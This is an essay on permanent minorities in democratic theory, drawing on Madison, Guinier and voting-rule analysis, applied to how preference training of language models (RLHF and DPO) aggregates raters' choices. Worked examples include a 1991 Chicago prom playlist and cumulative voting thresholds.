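# Permanent minorities and the assumption of uniform preferences in preference-trained AI models

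## What a permanent minority is, and how preference training counts choices

A permanent minority is a group whose members lose nearly every contested decision and have no realistic chance of joining a majority. The idea comes from democratic theory, where such groups pose a problem for majority rule. It also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers and usually combine those choices into one score per answer. If the same minority disagrees with the majority on question after question, the scores will tend to favor the majority's answers each time.

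The 1991 senior prom at Brother Rice High School, a Catholic school in Chicago whose students were 88% white and 12% black, is a small example. The Los Angeles Times, in *Keeping in Step With Racial Harmony* (1991), reported that the prom committee would build the playlist from the songs students mentioned most often. According to a later and more exact account in Gapers Block, a Chicago web magazine, the nearly all-white student council had every senior list three songs and chose those with the most nominations. Black students complained that they were too few to get their preferences onto the playlist, and they organised their own prom despite the administration's disapproval. On 3 May about 200 mostly white couples went to the official dance at a Marriott hotel, while close to 30 black couples danced at another hotel across downtown.

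Nobody seems to have designed the rule to exclude anyone, and it appears to treat every senior alike. The black students were also acting on a forecast, and whether it was right depends on how the white students spread their nominations. In a class of 100 seniors with the school's proportions, the 88 white seniors would make 264 nominations. If those fall evenly on 20 chart hits, each hit gets about 13, which narrowly beats the 12 each that three songs would get if all 12 black seniors named them. If the 264 scatter over 200 songs, those same three songs go to the top of the list. So a majority of 88 to 12 shuts out the minority's choices only if the majority also wants roughly the same things. The quarrel may also have been about more than music, as a San Diego student suggested to the Los Angeles Times.

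### The parts of the definition

Political theorists more often use the term "persistent" minority, as Abizadeh does in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* and Su (2019) does in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*. Su describes a society where most people value economic efficiency above everything else and a few are environmentalists. Efficiency and environmental protection often conflict, the society votes each time, and efficiency always wins. Four conditions must hold for the environmentalists to be in this position.

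A permanent minority has to be fewer than half of the people whose votes count, but it need not be small. In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a talk from 1994, the voting-rights lawyer Lani Guinier described a case she had worked on in Phillips County, Arkansas. Black voters made up 44% of the electorate there, but no black candidate had won a county-wide election that century. The county required a winner to take more than half the votes. A black candidate could lead the first round while white voters divided among several candidates, but the top two then met in a run-off two weeks later. White voters no longer had several candidates to divide among, and they united behind one.

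The members of a permanent minority also have to want something different from what the majority wants on the matters that come up. Most small groups agree with the majority about most things. Tastes can also overlap. Michael Oviedo, a San Diego student interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, preferred the city's new-wave station but also listened to the ones that played rap and dance music. A student like that gets something out of the evening whichever way a vote goes. San Diego's schools told their disc jockeys to play a mix, which seems to have worked, but no ethnic group there made up more than two-thirds of a school, so it was an easier case than Brother Rice.

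A minority is permanent only if the same people lose each time. A rotating minority, whose membership changes from one decision to the next, is a normal result of voting, and few people object to it.

Finally, a permanent minority must have no realistic prospect of forming a new coalition. Su's environmentalists might still persuade some of their neighbours. In Phillips County, agreement wasn't enough. Sam Whitfield, a black candidate who had led in the first round of an election, testified about a conversation with the white candidate who came third. That candidate told him that Whitfield was the best qualified and right on the issues, but that a white farmer could not say so publicly and remain in the county. Guinier, building on James Madison's theory, argues that a majority has reason to be fair only while it might lose members to the minority. The legal scholar Richard Briffault, in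 *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* (1995), states the condition as everyone having an equal opportunity to be in the majority, which a deep and lasting division can take away.

### Why an average cannot show the difference

This report uses three terms to apply the definition to language models. A prompt is a request to the model. A rater is a person whose choices between answers become training data. A contested prompt is one for which two groups prefer different answers.

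Suppose 100 raters each judge 100 contested prompts, and every prompt splits them 88 to 12. Each prompt leaves 12 raters on the losing side, which makes 1,200 losses in total. If the losses are spread evenly, each rater loses 12 times. If the same 12 raters lose every time, they each lose 100 times and the other 88 never lose.

| | Losers rotate evenly | Losers are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the winning answer | 88% | 88% |
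| Raters who lose every time | 0 | 12 |
| Raters who never lose | 0 | 88 |
| Agreement for the worst-off rater | 88% | 0% |

The average is the same in both columns because it depends only on the total number of agreements, 8,800 out of 10,000 rater–prompt pairs, and not on how they are distributed. A developer's report that raters agree with the model's answers 88% of the time could therefore describe either column.

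Chance alone won't produce the right-hand column. If each prompt's 12 losers were drawn at random, about 95% of raters would lose between 6 and 18 times. But noticing a rater who loses all 100 times requires linking that person's choices across many prompts.

Real groups will fall between the extremes. Suppose the 12 lose 60 times out of 100. The remaining 480 losses are spread over the other 88 people, at between five and six each, and people still get the answer they prefer 88% of the time on average. The number of contested prompts also matters. If we add 900 prompts on which everybody agrees, the fixed losers get the answer they prefer 90% of the time, against 100% for everyone else. That might be a minor irritation or a serious grievance, depending on what the contested prompts are about.

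### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of training on such choices. It starts with a model that has already learned to write by predicting large amounts of text (pretraining) and has usually also been trained on example answers. RLHF then proceeds in three steps.

1. **Collecting choices.** A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer gathers many such choices.
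2. **Fitting a reward model.** The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers raters chose come out higher than the ones they rejected.
3. **Training the policy.** The policy is the language model that writes the answers. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats preference training as a kind of voting, describes a record of a choice as having three parts: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't identify the rater. With a split of 88 to 12, the rotating raters and the fixed ones would therefore produce exactly the same file, and no analysis of that file could recover the difference.

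A minority's choices may be underrepresented in the data even before a model is trained on it. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take a majority vote among the raters of each pair, keep the winner, and discard the split as noise. If three raters drawn at random judge each pair, a group that makes up 12% of the pool will hold the majority, and so decide the recorded answer, on about 4% of panels. With panels of five, the figure is about 1.4%.

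The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater picks one over the other. Developers commonly fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. As Halpern and colleagues put it, this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a truth they share. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, to prompts that no rater faced, on behalf of users (the people the finished model answers), most of whom never rated anything.

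The third step can turn a lead into a clean sweep. Training normally includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Under ideal conditions, which real training only approximates, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the score, and π_base the starting model's probability of giving that answer. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and raters split 88 to 12 between them. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the scores roughly two points apart. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the majority's answer about 88% of the time and the minority's about 12%, which matches the split among raters. With β at 3, the same choices by the same raters lead to a policy that gives the majority's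 answer 99.75% of the time. The developer picks β, most likely with other things in mind, and this determines whether the minority's answer appears one time in eight or one time in four hundred.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. It makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. But it is trained on the same kind of record of choices, so it does not recover any information about who chose what.

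### Three complaints that sound alike

When a group of users says that a model serves them badly, they may mean at least three things, which people often confuse. Speakers of a dialect, for example, might get stiff, standard-language replies when they would prefer ones closer to their own speech.

Dialect speakers may have been outvoted. In that case, they were among the raters and chose the dialect answers, but most other raters chose the standard ones, and training followed the majority. The idea of a permanent minority describes this complaint. Raising the group's share of the rater pool from 12% to 15% would do very little to change this, at least where training pushes hard towards the winning answer.

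A minority may also have had no vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that the comparisons come from a small subset of possible evaluators, whose judgments are used to represent a much broader population. Suppose dialect speakers are 12% of users but absent from the pool. The obvious fix is to recruit them in proportion, making them 12 of every 100 raters. If the other 88 split 44 to 44, the dialect speakers decide the result. If the other 88 all disagree with them, the dialect speakers still lose, 88 to 12, but their disagreement is at least recorded.

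American voting rights cases drew a similar distinction. Briffault describes a first generation of cases under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which challenged barriers to voting such as literacy tests, and a second generation about "vote dilution", where black citizens could vote but the electoral system kept their votes from electing anyone. Barriers and dilution can make each other worse. Guinier reported that black residents were 53% of the population of Phillips County but only 44% of its electorate. Age may explain part of that gap, but she also described polling places that moved about eleven times in two years, in a county where 40% of black residents had no access to a car, truck or van. If the electorate had matched the population, the run-off rule would have favoured black voters instead.

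The remaining possibility is that the votes had little to do with it. A model pretrained on hardly any of the dialect will write it badly, whatever raters prefer. Preference training does little to fix this because, as the formula above shows, it multiplies the starting probability of an answer. If a good dialect reply starts at one in a million, the two-point advantage with β at 3 raises it only to about one in 2,500. Raters may never see such a reply, since the answers they compare usually come from a model. Even a pool made up entirely of dialect speakers would then be choosing between two poor imitations. This group first needs more text in its dialect, which a fairer way of counting choices would not provide.

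If a finished model does poorly for dialect speakers in a test, the cause could be scarce training text in the dialect, raters who spoke it but were outvoted, or a lack of such raters. Comparing the model before and after preference training helps to isolate the first cause, because scarce text hurts both versions. Distinguishing between the other two requires records of who the raters were and what each of them chose.

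## Madison and Guinier on majorities that never change

Dialect speakers who choose answers in their own dialect but are outvoted by a larger group of raters have an old complaint. James Madison described it to Thomas Jefferson in a letter begun on 24 October 1787, a few weeks after helping to write the US Constitution. Two centuries later, Lani Guinier made it on behalf of black voters in the American South. Madison and Guinier largely agree about when majority rule is fair but disagree about what to do when it isn't.

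### Madison's fictitious society

Some of Madison's contemporaries favoured small, simple democracies in which the majority decides everything. Madison writes in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that their reasoning starts from an "altogether fictitious" case in which citizens with equal political rights also have the same interests and feelings in every respect.

Madison granted that the reasoning for majority rule would be conclusive in a society where everyone wanted the same things. The majority's interest would be the minority's too, and people could disagree only about how to serve it. A vote would then settle what he called "mere opinion" about the good of the whole, and the majority's view would be the safest guide. If a village needs a well that everybody will drink from, for example, the villagers might disagree only about where to dig. Those who are outvoted lose only the argument,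 and if the majority is right, they get water like everyone else.

The French mathematician Condorcet had quantified this idea two years before Madison's letter. If 101 villagers each have a 60% chance of being right about the water, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the calculation assumes that one answer is right for all of them. If the villagers already know where the water is and are voting on whose field to dig up, there is no such answer, so adding voters does not make the majority more likely to be right.

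Madison's fictitious case can be called the homogeneity assumption, the premise that everyone shares one set of preferences, so that disagreement is only error or chance. Madison thought no society ever had been, or could be, "so homogeneous a mass of Citizens". Property divides people into creditors and debtors, landowners, merchants and manufacturers. Religion, politics and loyalty to particular leaders also divide them. He admitted that a philosopher might find some of these quarrels ridiculous, but most people are not philosophers and will go on caring about them.

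Madison then asked whether a majority with a common interest would hold back from oppressing the rest. He argued that nobody lets a man judge his own case. If two people have a grudge against a third, nobody would leave the third person's rights to a vote among the three. Madison saw no reason to expect 200,000 people to treat 100,000 any better.

Madison considered three motives that might restrain a majority and found all of them weak. Regard for the general good ought to be enough, but in his experience it has little effect on individuals and least of all on a majority that holds public power. Concern for reputation fades as more people share the blame. It also depends on public opinion, which is the majority's opinion, so the majority sets the standard for judging its own conduct. As for religion, he observed that members of assemblies who have sworn an oath will join in acts that each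 of them would refuse in private. He thought that religion had much more often led people to oppress others than stopped them.

Madison wrote that in a republic the majority must ultimately decide, and Federman (2017), in *On Madison's Majoritarianism*, finds him defending majority rule again in 1833. His remedy for oppressive majorities was to make the society so large and varied that no single interest or passion would be likely to unite most of it in an unjust cause.

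For example, three towns of equal size might contain the same three religious sects, with a different sect making up 60% of each town and the other two 20% each. If each town governs itself, its largest sect can oppress the other two. If the towns merge, every sect has a third of the population and none can act without allies. Two sects might still combine against the third, but the next issue could produce a different pair.

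Madison added that a republic can also be too large, because people scattered over a vast territory would struggle to combine against rulers who oppressed them all. He wanted a government neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, and dependent enough on the people that it could not turn against everyone. He thought an absolute monarch might be neutral enough and a small republic might be dependent enough, and he hoped the new federal government would be both.

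Madison published a fuller version a month later as *Federalist* No. 10, one of the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support for the Constitution. In it, he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of other citizens or the community's lasting interests. A majority that differs from other citizens only in its taste in music is not yet a faction under this definition.

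*Federalist* No. 10 contains a second argument for a large republic. In a passage that the advocacy group Common Cause quotes, Madison argues that people who share an unjust motive will find it harder there to discover their own strength and act together. This gives some protection when a majority has to organise itself, but none when somebody else adds up the votes, as the student council did with the prom lists at Brother Rice.

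A more serious limit of the remedy is that a larger population helps only if it brings in new divisions that cut across the old one. Merging the three towns helped because each had a different majority. If three towns each split 88 to 12 along the same line, merging them produces a larger town with the same split. Race in the United States has often been a division that persists in larger populations, and Madison's argument offers little against it. Briffault remarks that the slaveholders at the Convention would not have thought to worry about the denial of political equality to black Americans.

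### Three assumptions behind winner-take-all rule

Guinier's ideas became famous after President Clinton nominated her in April 1993 to head the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Wall Street Journal labelled her a "quota queen", and Clinton withdrew the nomination in June, saying that some of her principles seemed anti-democratic to him. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* defends her by arguing that she never called for abandoning majority rule and wanted only to correct its excesses.

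Guinier objected to winner-take-all voting. Most American legislators represent a single district, and the candidate with the most votes gets the seat, so as few as 51% of the voters can hold all of the power. In the interview *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, she names three assumptions that make this look fair.

One restraint on a majority is that it may later lose power. Some of its members might defect to the minority, so it has a selfish reason to treat the minority as it would like the minority to treat it. Guinier calls this the golden rule, or reciprocity. It can restrain a majority where Madison found conscience, reputation and religion inadequate, because even a selfish majority fears losing.

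Another is that a voter whose candidate loses may still have allies in the legislature, because people who think as she does are the majority in some other district. If ten districts of equal size each split 51 to 49 and each side wins five, the losers in every district have members who share their views. If one side wins all ten, 49% of the voters elect nobody.

The remaining assumption is that the people of a district have enough in common for one person to serve them all. Guinier gives the example that, as a Pennsylvania resident, she had interests that the state's two senators would represent whether or not she had voted for them. This is the homogeneity assumption on a small scale and limited to certain subjects.

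A permanent majority need not fear defections, so reciprocity gives the minority only what Guinier calls a "hope or promise" of fair treatment. If the same majority also wins in every district, the minority has no allies elsewhere. Guinier says that shared interests also fail to protect the minority, but she explains this less, and some of those interests probably survive. For example, a senator's office can help constituents trace lost pension cheques whatever their politics. Briffault's version seems right to me as a matter of degree: shared residence can make up for losing only while it matters more to people than whatever divided them at the election.

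Guinier's argument does not depend on race. *How Radical Is Lani Guinier?* (Lewyn, 1994) quotes her as saying that majority rule may be unfair if any significant group ends up as "permanent losers". She also thought this dangerous, because people who always lose have little reason to take part in the system and some reason to want to overthrow it.

### Taking turns

Guinier objected to a majority winning every vote, not to it winning any particular one, and she proposed that majority and minority take turns. In a passage that Briffault quotes, she illustrates this with a family choosing a holiday or something to do on a rainy day. If the parents decided by a show of hands, the older children might win every time, so the parents suggest going to the cinema one night and playing video games the next.

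Briffault takes Guinier to mean that each side's share of the turns should roughly match its share of the population. If the same 12 people in a group of 100 would otherwise lose all of 100 equally important decisions, taking turns in proportion to their numbers would let them decide 12.

Taking turns reduces how often the average person gets their preferred outcome, from 88% of the time to about 79%, because each of the minority's turns pleases 12 people and disappoints 88. Somebody who cares only about the average will therefore prefer winner-take-all rule. The reduction is smaller if the minority can use its turns on the questions it cares about most, especially where the majority is nearly indifferent. A good voting system would let people show how strongly they feel, and Guinier thought she had found one in the way some companies elect their directors.

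### Cumulative voting and its threshold

Lewyn describes a city that is 59% white and elects a six-member council. If everyone votes by race and the whole city votes on every seat, each white candidate gets about 59% and the council is entirely white. The usual American remedy is to draw districts so that black voters are the majority in one or two of them. This works only if black voters live close together, and whoever draws the map decides who counts as a group. Guinier preferred such districts to ones drawn without regard to race, but she did not think they went far enough.

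Under cumulative voting, each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can spread them across candidates or give several to one. Guinier's example in *Tests of Political Fairness* is a council with five seats, where each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. She argues that this lets voters sort themselves into new groups at every election. It would suit black voters where they vote as a bloc, and Latino voters too scattered for anyone to draw a district around them. Small local parties could use it too.

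How large must a group be to win a seat against everyone else's opposition? Let there be *n* seats and *V* voters, of whom *m* belong to the group. The members give all their votes to one candidate, who receives *nm*. The other voters have *n*(*V* − *m*) votes between them. To keep that candidate out they must put *n* others ahead, and the best they can do is to spread their votes evenly, which gives each of the *n* candidates *V* − *m*. The group is therefore sure of a seat when

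$$nm > V-m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{m}{V} > \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Briffault describes a city with 1,000 voters and five seats. A group of 167 voters, just over a sixth, can give one candidate all 835 of its votes. The other 833 voters have 4,165 votes, only 833 for each of five candidates, so at least one of the five must finish behind the group's candidate. By the same reasoning, a group that divides its votes evenly among *k* candidates is sure of *k* seats if its share of the voters is more than *k*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of seats. In Lewyn's city, with six seats, a united 41% could count on two seats but not quite on a third.

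A smaller group may win no seats. Whether a group with 12% of the voters, like the black seniors at Brother Rice, wins one depends on how many seats there are.

| Seats to fill | Share needed to be sure of one seat | Seats that a united 12% can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 50% | 0 |
| 5 | just over 16.7% | 0 |
| 7 | just over 12.5% | 0 |
| 8 | just over 11.1% | 1 |
| 16 | just over 5.9% | 2 |

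These guarantees hold even against a perfectly organised majority. If the other 88% split their votes among too many candidates, a 12% minority may win a seat even when fewer than eight are being filled. The minority can also find allies. With five seats, it needs about another 5% of the voters to be sure of winning one. Still, whoever chooses the size of the council largely decides which minorities can win a seat on their own.

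The system also requires a lot of discipline from the group. In an example from Guinier's book, 250 of 1,000 voters are black and there are ten seats, so 91 voters are enough to win one. She imagines two groups of 91 black voters winning a seat each, and the remaining 68 joining 23 sympathetic white voters to win a third. Briffault doubts that ordinary voters could organise themselves this precisely, or that a candidate with 91 supporters would send any further supporters to a rival. Without that discipline, a group large enough to win two or three seats might win just one.

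He thinks the single transferable vote would serve her aims better. Voters rank the candidates, and votes for an eliminated candidate, or votes beyond what a winner needs, move to the next names on those ballots. Suppose 300 of 1,000 voters belong to a minority, there are three seats, and the minority splits 170 to 130 between two candidates. When the weaker candidate is eliminated, his supporters' votes go to the stronger, who then has 300, above the 251 needed to win. Under cumulative voting, with three votes per voter, the same split could leave the minority without a seat, because its leading candidate would have 510 votes and three majority candidates could have 700 each.

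American experience with cumulative voting is mixed. Illinois used it for the lower house of its legislature from 1870 to 1980, in districts with three seats. Party leaders often agreed to nominate only three candidates between them, so the weaker party got a seat but voters had no choice. In 1994 a federal judge ordered cumulative voting for Worcester County, Maryland, partly because it lets people group themselves by their views. An appeals court overturned his order and deferred to the county's preference for districts.

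### Voting rules inside the legislature

Winning a council seat may only move the problem from elections to the council's own votes. If four white members ignore a lone black member, she will lose every vote four to one, just as her voters lost before. In the most controversial part of her work, Guinier argued that courts should sometimes change a legislature's own rules in such cases, if someone could prove deep and consistent racial polarisation there.

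Guinier proposed cumulative voting on bills. Members would get a stock of votes to use across a linked series of proposals, so that a minority could save its votes for what mattered most to its constituents. She also suggested requiring more than a simple majority on certain issues, or giving the minority a veto on issues critical to it. Briffault shows that these last two options differ more than she implied. On a council of five white and four black members, a two-thirds rule lets the white members pass a measure with one black vote. If the minority has a veto, so that a measure needs the consent of most of the black members, two of the four can block it.

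Briffault agrees that permanent minorities are a problem, writing that it is hard to say people govern themselves if their votes never affect government. But he doubts that the remedies would work. Cumulative voting needs a known number of decisions, which a legislature doesn't have because members can amend bills, split them, merge them and send them back to committee. Somebody outside the legislature would have to decide which votes to link. This objection is much weaker when the list of decisions is fixed, such as twenty songs for a dance.

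His deeper objection is to larger majorities and vetoes, which make it harder for government to act. That protects a minority that wants to be left alone, but the black voters Guinier had in mind wanted government to do more, particularly about poverty. A white majority content with things as they are might prefer deadlock to a bargain. John C. Calhoun, the pro-slavery politician whose scheme of mutual vetoes hers resembled, understood that vetoes hinder action and wanted government to do less. Guinier hoped that legislators would behave like jurors, who must listen to one another because they need a unanimous verdict. But jurors are under pressure to finish a single case, while a legislature can often adjourn without acting.

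Strong vetoes can also give power to the people who least need protection. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that limits on majorities are essential to democracy but can also subvert it. Briffault gives the example of the US Senate, where in the early 1990s senators from the 26 smallest states could form a majority while representing less than a fifth of the population.

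Guinier insisted that her concern was fair procedures, not particular results. Briffault is unconvinced, because a court could detect an unfair procedure only by looking at results. It would have to decide which bills mattered to black residents, how much each was worth, whether a compromise counted as a win, and whether the legislature was racially polarised. Voters may divide sharply by race over two candidates but much less sharply over taxes or crime, where class and personal philosophy divide people of the same race. A group that loses every election might therefore not lose on every issue.

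He argues that federal courts could supervise a handful of badly polarised legislatures, but if most legislatures are badly polarised, the same remedy would put federal judges in charge of much of local government. He suspects that taking turns works in a family because its members already trust one another and share aims, which a court cannot order people to do. I find this more persuasive about American legislatures than about turn-taking in general, because members of a tennis club can follow a rota for court time even if they dislike one another.

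### Whether the remedy is Madison's

Guinier presented herself as an heir of Madison, and Briffault thinks she had a good claim to be one. In *Conflicting Representations*, Graber (1996) places her closer to the Anti-Federalists, who opposed Madison's Constitution. They complained that large election districts would produce too few representatives to reflect all the interests in society. One of them, writing as the Federal Farmer, demanded that each order of people have an actual share in making the laws.

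Graber contrasts Guinier and Madison on what a representative should do. Guinier wanted delegates, who pursue what their constituents want and answer to them for it, while Madison wanted trustees, who use their own judgment. Madison expected voters in a large and varied district to choose someone widely known for good sense, and he favoured long Senate terms so that senators could resist a passing public mood. A delegate who follows constituents more faithfully helps black voters if the constituency is black, but a white delegate who does the same for white voters who oppose civil rights laws will oppose those laws too.

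Graber cites a 1994 poll in which about half of Americans thought the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. He suggests that fairer representation might give the left-wing Rainbow Coalition ten more seats and the Christian Coalition fifteen more. He cautions that wording affects poll results, since support for helping "the poor" ran 39 points higher than support for "welfare". The evidence for high-minded trustees is no stronger. Graber doubts that the median voter of the 1960s wanted civil rights laws as strong as the ones Congress passed, but he also mentions an early study that found members of Congress deferred to their constituents more on civil rights than on other subjects. He concedes that elites tend to mistake the interests of their class for fundamental rights.

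His reading fits parts of the *Federalist* better than the letter to Jefferson. The remedy Madison gave Jefferson relies on competing interests blocking one another, and it would work even if every legislator were selfish. Madison and Guinier are close on that point, but they disagree about majorities that one interest does unite. Guinier would guarantee the minority some wins, whereas Madison hoped that the size of the republic would usually prevent such majorities from forming.

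Madison and Guinier also differ over what counts as tyranny. For Madison, a majority is tyrannical when its policies violate other people's rights. Graber quotes Guinier as finding tyranny, in extreme cases, where a majority has disproportionate power based on its prejudices. He objects that this seems to allow prejudice when the majority's power is proportionate. If 60% of the people favour white supremacy, 30% favour racial equality and 10% favour black supremacy, a legislature that balanced the three views fairly would still be doing wrong. Graber allows that Guinier no doubt expected courts and constitutional rights to deal with the worst policies. But his objection shows that people still need rights when each group has a fair share of the decisions.

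Madison's definition also leaves out a group that never hears its music at a dance. Nobody has a right to hear a particular song, so the group has no complaint under *Federalist* No. 10. Guinier's idea of taking turns covers that group, although she was not always clear about why it should. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Briffault quotes, complained that she never settled whether the wrong lies in a majority's permanence, its bigotry, or the very idea of ruling in a majority's interests. The answer matters at Brother Rice because the white seniors could outvote their black classmates on every song even if none of the white students were prejudiced.

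## Whether losing every vote is unfair, and whether the charge fits a trained model

The black seniors at Brother Rice could each nominate three songs, like everyone else in their class. If equal votes are all that fairness requires, they were unlucky but had no grounds for complaint. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equal votes are enough, and several of their arguments depend on how people divide and whether they can bargain. A pool of raters differs from a town council in both respects, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

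### Equal votes and equal treatment

Su calls people who think that equal votes are enough "pure proceduralists". Their case rests on the properties of majority rule, which Christiano's *Political Equality* (1990) illustrates with five passengers voting on whether to allow smoking in their train compartment. The rule ignores who casts which vote, so the result stays the same if a smoker and a non-smoker exchange votes. It also favours neither option, since each needs three votes. Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that has both properties, always produces an outcome and lets one extra vote break a tie. Any rule that helped the non-smokers would lack at least one of these properties. For example, giving them two votes each would treat the passengers unequally, and letting them win with only two votes would treat the options unequally.

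Proceduralists often measure a voter's power as the chance that her vote decides the result, calculated before anyone knows what the others want. If the other four passengers are each equally likely to vote either way, they split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, so each passenger has a 37.5% chance of deciding. Members of a persistent minority have as much power as everyone else by this measure. Critics think the measure is flawed because it ignores voters' actual preferences.

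Christiano accepts that majority rule distributes votes equally but doubts that equal votes are enough for political equality. Suppose the passengers must also decide whether to play the radio. Someone who cares mainly about smoke could offer her vote on the radio to someone who cares mainly about music, in return for his vote on smoking. She can do this only if she knows what the others want and can strike a deal, so Christiano concludes that political equality must also cover information and the ability to build coalitions.

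Others object to the results themselves. Su reports that a majority vote can look, to a group that is certain to lose, like an offer to settle the matter by tossing "a biased coin". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can happen even when a majority tries to treat a minority well, because the majority follows its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never shares. The entry's main example is Indigenous peoples in developed countries.

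In a 2008 book, Christiano argued that a permanent minority is not treated equally. People have an interest in correcting for other people's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never gets its way can do neither. Because everyone can see its basic interests losing out, the society publicly treats its members as inferiors. His reason for obeying majority decisions one dislikes was also equal treatment, so he thinks democracy loses at least some of its authority over a permanent minority. His argument depends on the decisions shaping a world that everyone shares and has a roughly equal stake in, and on the same groups opposing each other on most of those decisions.

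*The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) examines the remedy in Christiano's book, a minimum standard that no group's interests may fall below. Ten objects that other groups, such as migrants or harshly sentenced criminals, can fall below it too and may suffer worse injustices than a persistent minority does. He also attributes the minority's position to how interests happen to cluster, which may be accidental, rather than to any public denial of equality. He seems right about the cause, but a council that knows about the pattern and could easily change it is responsible for leaving it alone.

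Su adds that nobody has a good way to measure how bad the results must be. She argues that the majority should have to justify its decisions publicly, so that a minority can see whether anyone considered its arguments. On this view, an environmentalist who loses every vote is still an equal if the other side has listened and could have changed its mind.

### Whether numbers are power

Abizadeh argues that persistent losers lack power, not just luck, even when every vote counts the same. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, quote his account of "the power of numbers", which a voter has when many others are disposed to act as she does, even if she has no control over them. On this account, if a majority tends to want what she wants on many issues, she has more power than a voter who lacks that support. Abizadeh concludes that equality sometimes requires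 unequal procedures, such as federalism, which can let a national minority govern a region where it is the majority.

Ingham and Kolodny test this on a country where 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. The measure would still pass if any one voter, white or black, changed sides, so the voters seem equally powerless as individuals.

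A defender of Abizadeh could reply that a white voter would change sides only if whatever shapes white opinion had changed, which would have moved the other white voters too. Ingham and Kolodny reject this way of measuring power, because finding out what someone can do requires holding the past fixed and changing only the action. They imagine a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. If he had not prayed, the forecast would probably have been dry, and so would the afternoon, but he has no power over the weather.

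They also construct a case where a minority voter has more power than a majority voter. Two of the other four voters always oppose her, and the remaining two usually do. Suppose those two join her a quarter of the time. She then loses three votes in four, but she wins the rest three to two, so her vote decides them. Abizadeh's own measure gives partial credit to a vote on the winning side and full credit to a vote that decides the outcome. When she supports a measure, her yes vote has an expected score of 0.25, while a yes vote from a constant opponent would score 0.19. A no vote would score 0.70 from her and 0.56 from him.

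The objection is even stronger for preference training, because a reward model's scores can change by small amounts. If 100 raters split 88 to 12, the two answers' scores are about two points apart. That gap would shrink by about 0.09 if one of the 88 switched and grow by about 0.10 if one of the 12 did. A rater in the minority therefore has about as much influence over the score as a rater in the majority.

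Ingham and Kolodny mention other grounds on which persistent losers might complain. The losers' preferences go unsatisfied vote after vote, the policies that win may oppress them, and they have less power as a group even if no individual does. For example, the 88 raters could reverse the scores if they all switched, while the 12 could only widen the gap. An outvoted group of raters would have to base its complaint on grounds like these.

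### Majorities that come apart

Some political scientists defend majority rule by arguing that it protects the worst-off minority better than rules requiring larger majorities do, because a bare majority is easy to break up.

Suppose three groups of equal size are dividing a budget of 90 million by majority vote. Two of them agree to take 45 million each. The third, left with nothing, can offer one of them 60 million and keep 30 million. The group now excluded can then make its own offer. Two groups can always replace a division with one they both prefer, so groups that foresee this have a reason to share from the start.

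Requiring a larger majority can shut out a small group. Suppose eight voters form groups of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the group of two is as useful an ally as either of the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it together and no one needs the smallest. If it needs seven, all three groups must agree, which mainly helps whoever likes things as they are. So a person who did not know which group she would belong to, and who wanted to limit how bad her worst outcome could be, might choose simple majority rule.

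This counts against one of Guinier's proposals, that legislatures should sometimes require more than a simple majority, but not against cumulative voting or taking turns. The argument also requires several issues, members who are free to bargain, and no single group that can win alone. These conditions hold fairly well in a parliament of several small parties. But when a united 88% faces a united 12%, the majority doesn't need the minority's support, so the argument doesn't apply to permanent minorities, whom it was meant to reassure.

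Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, makes a related argument for frequent referendums. People have many identities besides an ethnic or religious one, and he expects them to divide differently on different questions, so that nobody is always in the minority. This may well be true of most countries, but a group that loses 99 votes out of 100 is not always in the minority either, and its single win might concern something it hardly cares about.

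### Guinier's assumptions applied to raters

Guinier thought that winner-take-all rule looks fair because people assume that a majority fears losing its members, that losers have allies who win elsewhere, and that neighbours share most interests. Each assumption may or may not hold for preference training.

A rater who agrees with the majority on one prompt may well disagree with it on the next, but this risk doesn't restrain her because raters usually judge their pairs alone. They don't know how others chose and can't form a coalition, and the developer treats their choices as reports of what they like. They also can't make the trade that Christiano described. A dialect speaker who cares a lot about dialect and hardly at all about bullet points can't offer her choices about bullet points in exchange for support on dialect. Guinier's golden rule and the argument from unstable majorities therefore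 lack the mechanism they rely on. Minorities might still rotate by accident, if raters divide along different lines on different prompts.

Only the developer has a fear like the one Guinier had in mind, since unhappy users can switch to a competitor. But 12% of voters may hold the balance of power, so a political party that treats them badly could lose an election. A company that treats 12% of its users badly loses at most those users, and it may not mind much if they were paying little.

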